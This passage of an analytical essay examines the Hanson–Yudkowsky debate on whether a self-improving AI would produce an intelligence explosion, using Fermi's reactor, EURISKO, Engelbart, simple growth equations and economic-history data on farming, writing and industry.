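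Yudkowsky's reply deals with the Braille example, but it moves his claim to something much harder to observe. A researcher can measure how much of a brain responds to the fingers, but cannot observe the rule that produced the change. Pearson answered that nobody knows how deep the adaptation goes, or whether any fixed rules underlie it. He said a process can optimize without fixed rules, since evolution has worked with varying ways of passing on genes and varying rates of reproduction. Neither man offered evidence. The reply also makes Yudkowsky's claim difficult to refute, because a fixed rule further down might explain any apparent change in how someone learns.

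The same objection might seem to apply to an AI, since a program that rewrites itself still runs on a processor with a fixed set of basic instructions. In June, Yudkowsky had already agreed that the machine code, and ultimately the laws of physics, would be a protected level "of a sort", but said that none of the optimizing would happen there. A processor adds numbers in the same way whatever program it is running, while a brain contributes ideas and mistakes of its own, regardless of what the person has learned.

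This suggests that it is more useful to ask how much of our thinking depends on the fixed part of the brain than whether such a part exists. If the brain's rules of adaptation are like a processor's instructions, and people learn most of their ability to think on top of them, then culture has already rewritten most of what matters. Culture has changed much less if most of that ability comes from the rules themselves. Evidence about how much of human ability comes from brains and how much from teaching would help to decide between these two possibilities.

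Another commenter doubted that there was a clear line between knowledge and intelligence. In a computer, programs are a kind of data. Similarly, a person who watches someone tie a knot and then ties it has turned what they saw into a procedure. The commenter suggested that cognition and knowledge might be the same thing seen from two angles, but also saw a difference. People can copy knowledge from one another but not cognition, a restriction that might not apply to AIs.

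### When the problem is the mind itself

Yudkowsky explained what would be new about an AI by comparing two tasks. The first is writing a chess program. A human programmer uses what she knows about chess, her metaknowledge about how to solve programming problems, and the algorithms of a brain that natural selection built. A sufficiently advanced AI could write the program in the same way, except that human programmers built its mind. In either case, the chess program has no effect on the mind that wrote it.

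In the second task, someone asks the AI for a better method of storing and retrieving memories than the one called X, which the AI's own memory also uses. If the AI finds a better method, it can install that method in itself, and it will then have a better memory when it works on its next problem, which may be how to improve its memory again. Yudkowsky described this as the metacognitive level having "collapsed to identity" with the object level, because the process that builds the AI's mind is now one of the problems the AI works on. A psychologist who discovers how memory works can teach people to memorize things more effectively, but she cannot replace her own hippocampus with a better one.

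James Andrix, another commenter, thought this would apply to almost anything such an AI learned. If it had worked out how to tell breeds of dog apart, it could trace the steps it used and turn them into a fast routine in its own code. People get faster at recognizing dogs with practice, but they can't choose how, because they have no access to their own algorithms.

Hal Finney, a professional programmer, asked what "better" would mean in the memory example. A new method might store memories more easily but retrieve them less easily, or give better answers more slowly. He also said he would expect to be able to significantly improve few standard algorithms. Yudkowsky replied that a reasonably sophisticated AI would have beliefs about why remembering things was useful and which of its other tasks depended on it, so it could judge a new method by how much it helped. An AI without that understanding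 would find it harder to rewrite itself, and human programmers would probably do most of the work of improving it. This reply addresses how to judge an improvement, but not Finney's doubt about whether a good algorithm leaves much room for one.

Hanson had made a related point in June, when he wrote that being able to change its own meta level need not give a system "anything like the wisdom to usefully make such changes". Yudkowsky accepted this for weak systems, and had compared a weak AI trying to improve itself to a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. An AI would have to understand its own design well enough to find improvements, and those improvements would have to help it find more.

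## How strong must a self-improvement loop be?

A system can feed its improvements back into itself and still stop improving after a few rounds. Whether it keeps going depends on how much further gain each gain produces. Yudkowsky explained this with the story of the first nuclear reactor in a post of 24 November 2008, included in his debate book with Hanson.

### Fermi's pile

In 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues stacked layers of uranium and graphite in a squash court at the University of Chicago. A uranium atom releases neutrons when it splits. Some escape from the pile, and some hit other uranium atoms and split them too. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that go on to split another. If k is below 1, each generation of neutrons is smaller than the last, and the reaction dies out. If k is above 1, each generation is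 larger.

Fermi had calculated that the pile would reach a k of 1 between its 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December, with 57 layers in place, his team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in small steps. At each step the radiation rose for a few minutes and then levelled off. In the afternoon Fermi ordered the rod out by another twelve inches and predicted that this time the reading would keep climbing, which it did. With k now at 1.0006, the intensity doubled every two minutes. When he shut the pile down 28 minutes later, it had doubled fourteen times, to about sixteen thousand times its starting level. A pile with a k of 0.9994 would have been almost identical, but its reading would have levelled off.

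How fast a reaction grows depends on the length of each generation as well as on k. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the technical report at the end of the debate book, pointed out that about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the further decay of the fragments. The pile needed these late neutrons to get k above 1, and waiting for them slowed its growth. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second. Doubling would still have taken about 1,150 generations, but each generation would have been over a thousand times shorter. Similarly, an improvement loop that runs through farming families could have the same k as one that runs through software and grow vastly more slowly.

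Improvements are less uniform than neutrons. Uranium atoms all split in much the same way, but a programmer who has changed a line of code has to think of a different change next time. Yudkowsky acknowledged this and suggested ignoring the individual differences and looking only at the average. But the average has no standard unit, since an "improvement" could be anything from a corrected typo to the invention of calculus.

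### A compiler that compiles itself

The next day Yudkowsky gave an example from programming. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions that a machine can run, and an optimizing compiler also makes those instructions run faster. Because a compiler is itself a program, its author can run it on its own code to get a faster compiler. But running the faster compiler on the same code gives no further improvement, because it is no better at optimizing and makes the same changes as before, only sooner.

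He then thought of an exception. A compiler might have a time limit that stops it from trying every possible change, in which case a faster version would get through more of them. If the first round made it 20% faster, the second would bring the total gain to 24% and the third to 24.8%, and it would level off at 25%. The rounds add 20, 4 and 0.8 percentage points, each a fifth of the one before, so k is 0.2. These figures depend on extra time always producing a proportional gain in speed, which Yudkowsky said was unrealistic.

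A loop with a much larger k can also fizzle. With a k of 0.9, a first gain of 20% eventually adds up to 200%, so the program levels off at three times its starting speed. With a k of 1.1, the same first gain leads to growth with no ceiling. After three rounds the two programs would have gained 54% and 66%, a difference an observer might not think important. After fifty rounds the first would have almost stopped improving, and the second would be more than 230 times as fast as at the start.

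### EURISKO

Yudkowsky also gave a real example, a program called EURISKO that the AI researcher Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as investigating extreme cases. Some of its rules proposed or altered other rules and could be applied to themselves. For instance, EURISKO changed its rule about extreme cases into one about cases close to the extremes. Lenat said most of the conceptual work had gone into finding a way to write the rules so that they could modify themselves without always breaking. He used the program to help design computer chips and to design fleets for Traveller, a space war game. EURISKO became champion of the game without having played a human before.

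Yudkowsky considered EURISKO more recursive than humans or natural selection, but its progress stalled. Its changes to itself led to too few further changes, even with Lenat helping to prune the rules. Yudkowsky thought it lacked "insight", meaning knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier, as calculus did in physics. EURISKO changed its rules blindly or by simple procedures, so it soon used up the improvements it could find.

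Hanson complained that Yudkowsky had ignored Lenat's own theory of what went wrong, which was that EURISKO had too little content. Lenat gave this theory as his reason for working on Cyc, a project in which people typed in facts, and Hanson found it plausible. Another commenter understood that EURISKO had never stopped by itself, and that Lenat had got bored of looking after it. One program can't settle which explanation is right, but it does show that a system can have access to its own rules and still make little use of that access.

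### Engelbart's tools

Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart. In a 1962 report, Engelbart proposed using computers to improve people's thinking, with carefully trained users and software that helped at every step of their work. His team would use its tools to make better tools. In 1968 he showed about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first mouse they had ever seen, along with email, video conferencing and linked documents. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

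Hanson thought that if the plan of his imaginary company UberTool could work anywhere, it should have worked for Engelbart, who understood early on what the tools would look like and led a skilled team for years. But the tools did not seem to make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson doubted that seeing a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because he thought most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

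Yudkowsky blamed the part of thinking that the tools did not help with. His figures of 20% and 2% for the writer with a word processor assume that Engelbart had overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing is struggling with the typewriter. He also thought Engelbart had planned for users as clever as Engelbart himself. As a contrast, he described how 43 people at Microsoft contributed to the shutdown menu in Windows Vista. They argued for over a year and produced a couple of hundred lines of code and an unimpressive menu.

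He gave two more numerical examples of how a team's advantage shrinks. If its tools make it 50% more productive, and this leads to a further 10% and then 1%, it ends up about two-thirds more productive, which is not enough to beat an outside world with a thousand times as many brains. The team also gets most of its technology from that outside world. If it creates only 1% of the progress it relies on, a 50% improvement in its own work raises the total by only 0.5%. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear pile in which only 1% of the uranium could take part in the chain reaction.

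All of these numbers are guesses, since neither man had measured how much the tools had sped up the making of tools. Yudkowsky had read the opening parts of Engelbart's report and admitted to "reading heavily between the lines". Hanson thought Yudkowsky's guesses were too low. When Yudkowsky had earlier put the advantage of having a computer at 10%, Hanson asked whether he really believed this even of people who create computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that he had been trying to be generous and was counting only gains that feed into still better tools. He doubted that computer science would be very far behind if no one had invented the mouse.

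Engelbart's case fits both explanations, and the two men agreed that a small team gets nearly all its progress from elsewhere. They differed on whether an AI would be in the same position. If progress depends on thousands of small insights from many people, an AI would need them too. Yudkowsky thought the obstacle was human intellectual labour that existing tools could not take over, but that a tool which was itself a mind could take over more and more of it.

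### A loop that already sustains itself

The human species as a whole does not depend on a larger outside world. On 1 December, Yudkowsky wrote that human knowledge builds on itself with a k above 1, while the brain's algorithms stay roughly constant. By his account, then, the loop running through farms, books and universities was already self-sustaining. EURISKO, by contrast, could rewrite its own reasoning rules, but its loop died out.

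So including something like the architecture of the minds involved is neither necessary nor sufficient for a loop to sustain itself. The people who told Yudkowsky that humanity was already improving itself were right that it had a working loop. They disagreed with him about what would happen if the mind's own algorithms became part of that loop.

In a postscript he expressed doubt about the figure for knowledge, admitting that he had called its growth exponential partly out of habit. He was not sure it made sense to say that humanity had learned as much since 1938 as in all its earlier history. Growth in output is more clearly exponential, because people reinvest part of what they produce. If knowledge has grown by similar amounts in each generation, its k is closer to 1.

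### Folding a curve into itself

Yudkowsky used bond interest to explain how adding a loop changes growth. Someone who holds a bond and spends the interest collects the same sum every year, so the total received grows in a straight line. This is y = mt, where y is the total, m the yearly interest and t the number of years. If the owner puts the interest into more bonds, the total grows faster the larger it already is. The equation becomes dy/dt = my, where dy/dt is the speed at which y is growing and m is now the interest rate, and y grows exponentially. He generalized this as replacing y = f(t), where progress depends on how long something outside has been pushing, with dy/dt = f(y), where the speed of progress depends on how much progress there has been already.

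On 5 December Yudkowsky returned to the subject because he and Hanson were stuck on the word "recursion". He imagined a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. The friend buys one bond that pays $500 a year and announces that he is using the power of recursion, but his income has risen only once and will stay at the new level. The friend next offers to invest 0.1% of everything he earns. That would be a real loop, but so weak that any stronger loop would easily outgrow it. Finally, the friend puts $100,000 into bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest, so the money grows by 4% a year and doubles about every eighteen years. To tell these cases apart, Yudkowsky asked whether a $10,000 windfall would lastingly raise the friend's earnings.

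He applied the same test to Tim Tyler's claim that Moore's Law already contained a loop. He asked what would happen if engineers at the chip maker Intel had to work on machines from 1998, or if they received sealed machines from 2018. He guessed that the doubling time of computing power would change from eighteen months to nineteen in the first case and seventeen in the second. He did not work at Intel and said he was open to correction. If the guess is right, Tyler's loop existed but was weak. But the effect depends on how much the engineers' computers change. In 2013 Yudkowsky noted that the largest processors had over two billion transistors and that engineers could no longer design them without computers, so taking the machines away altogether would presumably stop the work.

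To illustrate a strong loop, Yudkowsky imagined that the engineers were themselves software running on the chips they designed. The first doubling in speed would take eighteen months, the second nine and the third four and a half, and the speed would become infinite after three years. The equation for this is dy/dt = e^y. He did not expect this to happen, because physics limits how fast a computer can be. He was also less interested in faster minds than in better-designed ones, from which he expected much more. But in such a loop, the researchers could get past obstacles quickly. If chip design got stuck until someone had done another ten years of research, researchers running 64 times as fast as people would finish it in about eight weeks.

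Hanson objected that the model was extremely stark and left out things that even the simplest standard models of economic growth include. He also argued that if adding recursion means replacing one equation with another, then recursion is either present or absent, and Engelbart could not have been "insufficiently" recursive. Yudkowsky answered that the real question was whether a big change in a system's output would change the speed of its progress tremendously or only a little. Hanson said he did not know where "tremendous" began. He thought Yudkowsky might be able to define it in a very simple model, but he did not see how to extend that definition to a realistic one.

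### Flatline or blow up

Yudkowsky thought that a complicated chain of processes that feeds back into itself "should either flatline or blow up". He argued that steady progress at a pace people could follow would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, and he compared this to flying through an extremely narrow keyhole.

We can check this with a simple family of equations, dy/dt = y^a, where y is ability and starts at 1. The exponent a measures how strongly present ability affects further progress.

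| Value of a | y at t = 1 | y at t = 1.8 | y at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 36 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.0 | about 22,000 |
| 1.5 | 4.0 | 100 | infinite since t = 2 |

The differences are small at first and then become enormous, which supports Yudkowsky's warning against judging a loop by its early behaviour. When a is 1, every doubling takes equally long. When a is 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings occur before t = 2. The commenter Phil Goetz had identified this shortening of successive rounds as the key difference between foom and its supposed precedents.

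Growth at a constant rate requires a to be exactly 1, so the keyhole is narrow in that sense. But the curve for 0.5 keeps rising for ever, with each doubling taking about 1.4 times as long as the last. Every value of a between 0 and 1 gives growth that never stops but takes longer and longer to double. When a is close to 1, growth also looks steady for quite a while. At t = 1.8, y has reached 5.2 if a is 0.9 and 7.3 if a is 1.1, compared with 6.0 for steady growth.

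In the equations above, the folded version can grow faster than the original even when returns are less than proportional. With an exponent of 0.5, the folded curve reaches 36 at t = 10, while the unfolded curve, y = √t, reaches only 3.2. Yudkowsky told Hanson in a comment that the folded version would be slower with less than proportional returns, which is wrong for these equations if taken literally. A loop with diminishing returns can therefore be well worth having, even if it never explodes.

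The equations also don't specify units for t or y. If t is in years, the third curve goes to infinity in two years, and if t is in centuries, it takes two hundred. So a curve that "blows up" need not do so within weeks. There is no agreed unit for ability, y. Yudkowsky's own example was that a chess program's rating rises in roughly equal steps as its computing power grows exponentially. If the power doubles every year, the program's progress is exponential when measured in positions examined and linear when measured in rating points.

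Yudkowsky ruled out values of a below 1 on historical grounds. He believed that under the constant pressure of natural selection, brains had improved in a straight line or faster, and that with constant brains, human technology had grown exponentially or faster. Folding a straight line into itself gives an a of 1, and folding a curve that bends upwards gives an explosion. Only a curve that bends downwards gives less than 1, and he saw no sign of one in the past. For example, evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*.

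In 2013 Yudkowsky called a similar comparison "incredibly oversimplified", although he thought a more careful analysis came to roughly the same conclusion. Goetz cautioned that conditions might have favoured intelligence only for a time, and that we would notice the rapid rise because we are its result. Yudkowsky also acknowledged that deliberate redesign might run into diminishing returns where blind evolution had not.

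How narrow the middle ground is therefore depends on how well the record of evolution and technology predicts the difficulty of redesigning a mind. Yudkowsky had criticized Hanson for extending past trends across a change in their causes, and here he relied on the past himself. But he was extrapolating how hard improvements are to find, not how fast they are found, which he expected to change with the finder.

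### When improvements get harder to find

Goetz disputed "flatline or blow up", which he thought was the most important and controversial claim in the post of 1 December. He said that knowledge feeds on itself only when people keep spreading it into new fields. If they keep working on one problem, such as curing cancer or making faster chips, the returns become logarithmic, so it takes exponentially more effort to maintain the same rate of progress. He argued that an AI that kept studying how to improve itself would also be working on one problem and would get the same logarithmic returns. Goetz mentioned that the philosopher Nicholas Rescher had written about such diminishing returns in the 1970s and 1980s.

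Yudkowsky asked for an example of something that would hold an AI back, apart from a law of diminishing returns, which he thought past evidence had nearly ruled out. He agreed that some things slow human progress, such as bureaucracies that add paperwork whenever times are good. But he blamed these on people's stupidity and conflicting incentives, and asked why an AI would not get rid of any such mechanism. This did not address Goetz's main point, about diminishing returns. Goetz answered that these "exist and are powerful", and that no one could judge their effect by eye.

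Logarithmic returns would not necessarily stop a loop, because the loop also increases the effort. In a simplified chip industry, computers do all the research, the first doubling in speed takes eighteen months, and every doubling lets the research run twice as fast. If each doubling needs twice as much research as the last, every doubling takes eighteen months. If each needs three times as much, the second takes 27 months and the third about 40. If each needs only one and a half times as much, the second takes thirteen and a half months, the third about ten, and infinitely many doublings would take only six years in total. Improvements get harder to find in all three cases, but progress slows down only if they get harder faster than the system gets better at finding them.

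Michael Vassar, another commenter, replied to Goetz that the chip industry's output had been doubling faster than its inputs, at least if output is measured by the number of components on a chip. In 2013 Yudkowsky made the same observation about Intel's spending, and quoted Carl Shulman's remark that Intel does not employ 343 million people. This suggests that each doubling needed less than twice the research of the last. But these comparisons count only people and money. If faster computers were also making every engineer more productive, the true amount of research was growing faster than Intel's payroll. That productivity gain is Tyler's loop, so the evidence supports Yudkowsky only to the extent that he was right to guess the loop was weak.

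Vassar's other cases followed different patterns. He thought that cancer research had brought society a constant return of zero. Average life expectancy in the United States had risen in a straight line while income per person rose exponentially. Yudkowsky's 2013 list was just as mixed. He noted that the number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, but strongly doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He suspected that exponentially growing investment in science was yielding roughly constant progress each year because of the way people organize research. He concluded that no single law of growth covers all these cases.

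### Three outcomes

The 2013 report describes what might happen after people build an AI as able as a human expert. If k is well below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". For example, an AI that puts an amount of work w into improving itself might get back only the natural logarithm of w. If w is a million, it gets back about 14, and adding that 14 to the work raises the next result by only about one part in a million. If k is slightly above 1, the result is "intelligence combustion", in which AIs add to the growth of the world economy but no single AI contributes much. An "intelligence explosion" needs both a k far above 1 and short rounds of improvement.

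Yudkowsky expected the explosion, and thought that short rounds of improvement would be a large part of it. An AI that could improve its own code at once would not have to wait for a new chip factory. He compared an investment that returns a hundred times the money in a year with one that returns 1.001 times the money in an hour. Reinvesting the proceeds of the second every hour for a year would produce about 6,300 times the original sum. He admitted that the changes to the code would run out at some point, but thought that by then the AI would probably be clever enough to design new technology of its own.

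He also restated the keyhole claim in a slightly weaker form. A self-improving mind would either get stuck without outside help or break through into rapid growth, with a border in between where minds make slow, steady progress. He thought the border "need not be wide", and that a mind inside it would be moving towards the explosion anyway. That is true only if its doublings are getting shorter. In the first row of the table they are getting longer, so the mind is moving away from the explosion.

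Yudkowsky attributed the middle outcome roughly to Hanson, who had not confirmed that this was a fair account of his view. The argument Yudkowsky presented for it was that the world economy has grown roughly exponentially for many decades without collapsing or exploding.

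## Did better ways of innovating cause the great accelerations in growth?

If some innovations improve the process of innovation itself, growth should have sped up when people made them. Hanson looked for this pattern in "Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism", a post of 23 June 2008 that was the debate's only attempt to test Yudkowsky's theory against the historical record. He compared Yudkowsky's account of what drives progress with the times when life and the economy had changed pace. For the economy, he relied on a paper he had first drafted ten years earlier.

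### Three speeds of growth

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, tried to describe two million years of world output with a few curves. Nobody measured output for most of that time, but DeLong (1998), an economic historian, had estimated it from population, since most people used to live near subsistence and more output mainly meant more people. Hanson replaced DeLong's oldest estimates with newer ones, based partly on genetic evidence, and ended up with 54 data points.

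He then added up several quantities, each growing at its own steady rate. Suppose an economy has a large old part that doubles every thousand years and a tiny new part that doubles every ten. For a long time the new part makes almost no difference to the total. Once it overtakes the old part, the whole economy is soon doubling about every ten years.

Simply adding an old quantity x and a new quantity y fixes how quickly the new one takes over, so Hanson combined them as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a) to let that speed vary. When a is 1, this is x + y. When a is large, the total stays close to whichever quantity is bigger, so the economy switches abruptly, and when a is near 0 the switch is very gradual. The best-fitting value of a was 2.4 for the change from foraging to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. Hanson attributed the difference to farming competing with foraging for land and labour,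 while farming and industry helped each other.

| Growth mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Doubling time, Hanson's preferred version |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unexplained middle term | 58 years | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

Both versions have farming taking over a little after 5000 BC. In the preferred version, growth became about 250 times faster with farming and about 140 times faster with industry. But the industrial figure is based on the economy doubling every 6.3 years, which is faster than it has ever grown. Hanson expected it to reach that speed at the end of a long changeover, and thought it was still in the middle, doubling about every fifteen years. At its recent growth of about 3% a year, the economy takes more than twenty years to double. If we use the observed fifteen-year doubling, industry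 made growth only about sixty times faster.

Hanson also projected that, if the next jump resembled the earlier ones, the world economy might begin to double every one to two and a half weeks sometime in the next century.

Hanson did not claim to know what had caused any of the jumps. He wrote in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* that we do not know exactly what made growth rates change. In November 2008 he told Yudkowsky that by "farming" he meant whatever had changed the growth rate when farming began.

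### Hanson's test

To get predictions out of Yudkowsky's theory, Hanson sorted its examples into three ranks. At the top he put the arrival of a new kind of process that does the improving. Natural selection was one, human brains with culture were another, and a full AI would be the next. Below these he put changes to how such a process works, namely cells and sex in biology, and writing and science among people. At the bottom were ordinary inventions that open the way to others. If an innovation's rank largely determines its effect, he reasoned, the record should show that:

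- the biggest jumps in growth came with natural selection and human culture;
- the next biggest, which were much smaller, came with cells, sex, writing and science;
- all other jumps were smaller still.

For biology, he used a list of the main events in the fossil record: cells 3.8 billion years ago, thread-like bacteria 3.5 billion, single cells with a nucleus 1.8 billion, sexual reproduction among such cells 1.1 billion, and many-celled animals 0.6 billion. He placed perhaps two of the five, cells and sex, in the middle rank and none in the top. He wrote that human culture was not "remotely as noticeable" as any of them. He thought the record was too poor to expect a close match, and concluded only that it did not strongly support Yudkowsky's ranking.

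This comparison could hardly have had a different result. Natural selection began with the first molecules that copied themselves, before there were any cells to fossilize, so the list could not include its start. Culture is so recent that it would barely show up among events hundreds of millions of years apart. The list also gives only the dates when new forms of life appeared, which don't show how much faster evolution went afterwards.

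Hanson thought the economic record allowed a clearer test. The arrivals of humans, farming and industry had each raised the growth rate by a similar amount, whereas Yudkowsky seemed to expect the arrival of humans to have raised it by far the most. But Hanson measured that first jump by comparing the growth of the human population with the growth of animal brains, the largest of which had doubled in size about every 34 million years. He warned in his paper that the two are not directly comparable. His evidence is therefore weakest for the transition that matters most to Yudkowsky's case, when brains capable of culture first appeared.

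Hanson also thought the theory was wrong about the causes of growth. He understood Yudkowsky to be crediting writing with the growth that came with farming, and scientific thinking with the growth that came with industry, and he believed neither claim. He added that if an innovation's rank matters as little as his evidence suggested, an AI's ability to change its own workings might not produce one of history's most dramatic transitions.

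### What growth rates leave out

Yudkowsky thought Hanson was reading too much into him, and described how farming led by stages to cities and writing. Hanson asked what had happened to the claim that everything speeds up when a change reaches the meta level, the part of a process that does the improving. If past speed-ups had other causes, he wrote, "why worry that a future meta-level change will cause a speedup then?"

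Yudkowsky answered in November that he had never thought of deriving predictions like Hanson's, partly because he doubted that population and output measure how fast a process makes discoveries. He imagined a new kind of wolf that is 20% better at hunting but uses 10% more energy. If the supply of rabbits is limited, the new wolves replace the old ones and the land then supports fewer wolves, even though evolution has made them better hunters. Likewise, many human inventions have been better weapons, which do nothing to increase the number of people.

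He wanted to measure how quickly designs and ideas improve. For natural selection, he would look at how long a new adaptation takes to replace an old one after conditions change. He expected that sex had shortened this time and raised the limit on how complex an organism could be before mutations degraded it. But he thought it was hard to derive a prediction about fossils from this, and biologists had run into the same trouble. In 1966 George Williams pointed out that the liver fluke, a parasite of sheep and snails, goes through a far more complicated series of bodily forms than a frog does, so it is unclear which should be called more advanced.

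Yudkowsky also said that meta-level changes are rare, so most of the record would come from one innovation opening the way to another. Between the first sexually reproducing animals and the first humans, brains became more sophisticated while evolution kept working as before. He did not think this rarity meant such changes were weak, because a mutation that would speed up evolution over a thousand generations still dies out unless it helps its carriers within the next one or two. He expected Hanson to agree that societies neglect such improvements too, because the benefits are slow, uncertain and shared with everyone else.

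If Yudkowsky could not connect his ideas to history, Hanson wrote, "I sure hope you have some data you can connect them to." Yudkowsky replied that the need for data depended on how much he was asking of the theory. Someone predicting the next doubling time needs a close fit to the data, he argued, but he was asking only easy questions, like whether to expect fossil rabbits from before the age of animals. He counted whether an AI's rise would be smooth as another easy question.

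It is not obviously that easy. Yudkowsky's own case against a smooth rise relied on the pace of human evolution, although he doubted that Hanson could learn much from fossils.

He had a partial answer to Hanson's question. If growth can speed up for many reasons, then finding an ordinary cause for the farming acceleration does not show that a change at the meta level would have little effect. But he still needed a past example of such a change having a large effect, and writing and science are the obvious candidates.

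### Writing and farming

Hanson was right that writing did not cause farming, but Yudkowsky never claimed that it did. Farming comes first in both of Yudkowsky's accounts, which matches the archaeological evidence. People in the Middle East were growing crops more than ten thousand years ago. According to *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory*, writing developed in Mesopotamia and Egypt only about five thousand years ago, at about the same time as the first states.

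Yudkowsky's suggestion that writing grew out of record-keeping also holds up well for Mesopotamia. Most of the earliest clay tablets, from the city of Uruk, are accounts of things like grain, beer, livestock and workers' rations. Centuries passed before anyone there wrote down stories. The archaeologist Denise Schmandt-Besserat traced writing back further, to small clay tokens that farmers had used for thousands of years to count goods, though other scholars doubt that the tokens turned into written signs as directly as she proposed. The tablets mostly come from large institutions that tracked what they took in and gave out. This fits Yudkowsky's June version, with its tax collectors and cities, better than his November version, in which traders record debts. The pattern may not be universal, since the oldest surviving Chinese writing is a record of questions put to ancestors and gods.

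Rough population estimates favour Hanson on timing, because they show a large acceleration in growth ending before anyone could write. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, tabulated estimates going back a million years. Between 10,000 and 5000 BC, the world's population grew at a rate that would double it in about 15,000 years. The doubling time fell to about 2,000 years in the next thousand years, and to about 1,000 in the thousand after that. After writing appeared, it stayed between 1,000 and 1,150 years for the next two thousand years.

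Writing may still have made ideas improve faster, as Yudkowsky believed, without a visible effect on population, but no one has a count of ideas from 3000 BC to settle the question. Hanson explained farming by saying that people gradually learned more about plants and animals until they knew enough to stay in one place and live off what grew there. On that account, ordinary knowledge caused a very large acceleration once it reached a threshold, without anyone needing a better way of innovating.

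### Science and industry

Hanson argued that scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places and was of little use by itself. He guessed that industry depended instead on networks of specialists who worked somewhat like scientists, and that these networks could not form until the economy was large and dense enough.

Hanson's evidence was that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every fifteen years since 1750, when the world economy was taking around a century to double. He reasoned that whatever drove industrial growth was probably growing at the new, faster rate before the rest of the economy caught up, as journals were. He contrasted the spread of knowledge among specialists in a subject with the older pattern of seeds and tools passing from neighbour to neighbour. He called the evidence weak, since many small things grow fast for a while and he could have picked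 others.

But Hanson's guess partly supports Yudkowsky, who had counted specialization, like science, as knowledge about how to make discoveries. If Hanson was right, one of the three great accelerations did come from a better way of innovating, though he and Yudkowsky disagreed about which one.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for his work on the origins of sustained growth, gives an account that draws on both science and networks. He distinguishes knowing how to do something from knowing why it works. For most of history, people found techniques by trial and error with little idea of why they worked, so they could not easily tell how to improve them or which projects were hopeless. A lucky discovery would lead to a burst of invention, which then ran out.

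Mokyr argues that this changed in the eighteenth century, when people who studied nature and people who made things began to learn from each other regularly. The steam engine is a good example. Seventeenth-century experiments had shown that air presses with considerable force, and Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 used that pressure to push down a piston. Engineers spent the next hundred years trying to make such engines waste less fuel. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out a theory of the most work any heat engine could do. His theory became part of the foundation of thermodynamics, which later engineers used to design better engines. In the terms of Fermi's pile, one could say that technique alone had a k below 1, and that adding theory raised it above 1.

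Mokyr's account supports Yudkowsky better than anything in the history of farming does, because in it a change in how people found things out kept growth going while their brains stayed the same. It also supports Hanson's doubts about scientific thinking by itself, because the theories mattered only once there were skilled mechanics who could use them, and books and societies that could bring the theories to those mechanics.

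Science had less to do with how industrialization started. The spinning machines of the 1760s used almost no science, and some historians, notably Robert Allen, put more weight on Britain's high wages and cheap coal, which made labour-saving machines worth buying. Mokyr's theory mainly tries to explain why invention continued instead of petering out as it had before. It is also uncertain when growth accelerated. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, estimates that yearly gains in productivity became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. The first date is more than a century before the spinning machines and close to the founding of the first scientific societies, which would fit Mokyr's theory, but there is little data from that long ago.

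### More people, the same brains

It is possible that the accelerations needed no better method at all. Kremer's table comes from a paper in which he assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. One person's invention can serve everyone, so twice as many people will improve technology twice as fast. He wrote this as

growth rate of technology = g × p

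where p is the population and g is how inventive each person is, which stays constant. He also assumed that land limits the number of people a given technology can feed, so population rises only as technology does. Together these assumptions imply that population grows at a rate proportional to its own size, or dp/dt = cp², where c is a constant. This is the equation dy/dt = y^a again, with an a of 2. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

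The record roughly agrees. Between a million years ago and 1960, the population grew about 24,000-fold, and its growth rate rose about 6,800-fold. In Kremer's table, the doubling that began in 1650 took about 180 years, the next about 105 and the next about 40. Phil Goetz had said that human institutions do not keep halving the time each round takes. A population doubling is not a round of improvement in his sense, but for about three centuries the doublings did shorten in this way. Kremer could account for this without any change in brains or methods.

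The feedback loop broke once people became rich enough that they had fewer children, because better technology then no longer meant more inventors. Kremer built this into a fuller version of his model. The doubling of world population that began around 1980 will take more than fifty years. An AI that anyone with enough computers can copy would not be slowed in this particular way.

Kremer also tested the idea on the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. The regions that began with more people had faster technological progress afterwards, with the Old World ahead and Tasmania far behind. We would expect this if people are the source of ideas, though the larger regions also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate.

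Yudkowsky doubted that a hundred times as many farmers would produce a hundred times as many ideas. For natural selection, he guessed that the speed of improvement rises only with the logarithm of the population. Kremer considered a more general version of his model, in which each person's output of ideas can depend on the number of other people and on how much humanity already knows. He concluded that this model matched history only if total research output rose at least in proportion to population. If he is right, farming greatly sped up discovery just by feeding more people, without any improvement in how people innovated.

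But Kremer's model does worse on the farming era. There were about 24 times as many people in the year 1 as in 4000 BC, so the model predicts growth about 24 times faster, but in his own table growth is slightly slower. Hanson's separate modes would lead one to expect long stretches of fairly constant growth. Hanson compared his curves with a single accelerating one, which missed the data by 10% on average and went to infinity in 2004. His preferred version missed by 1.7% on average.

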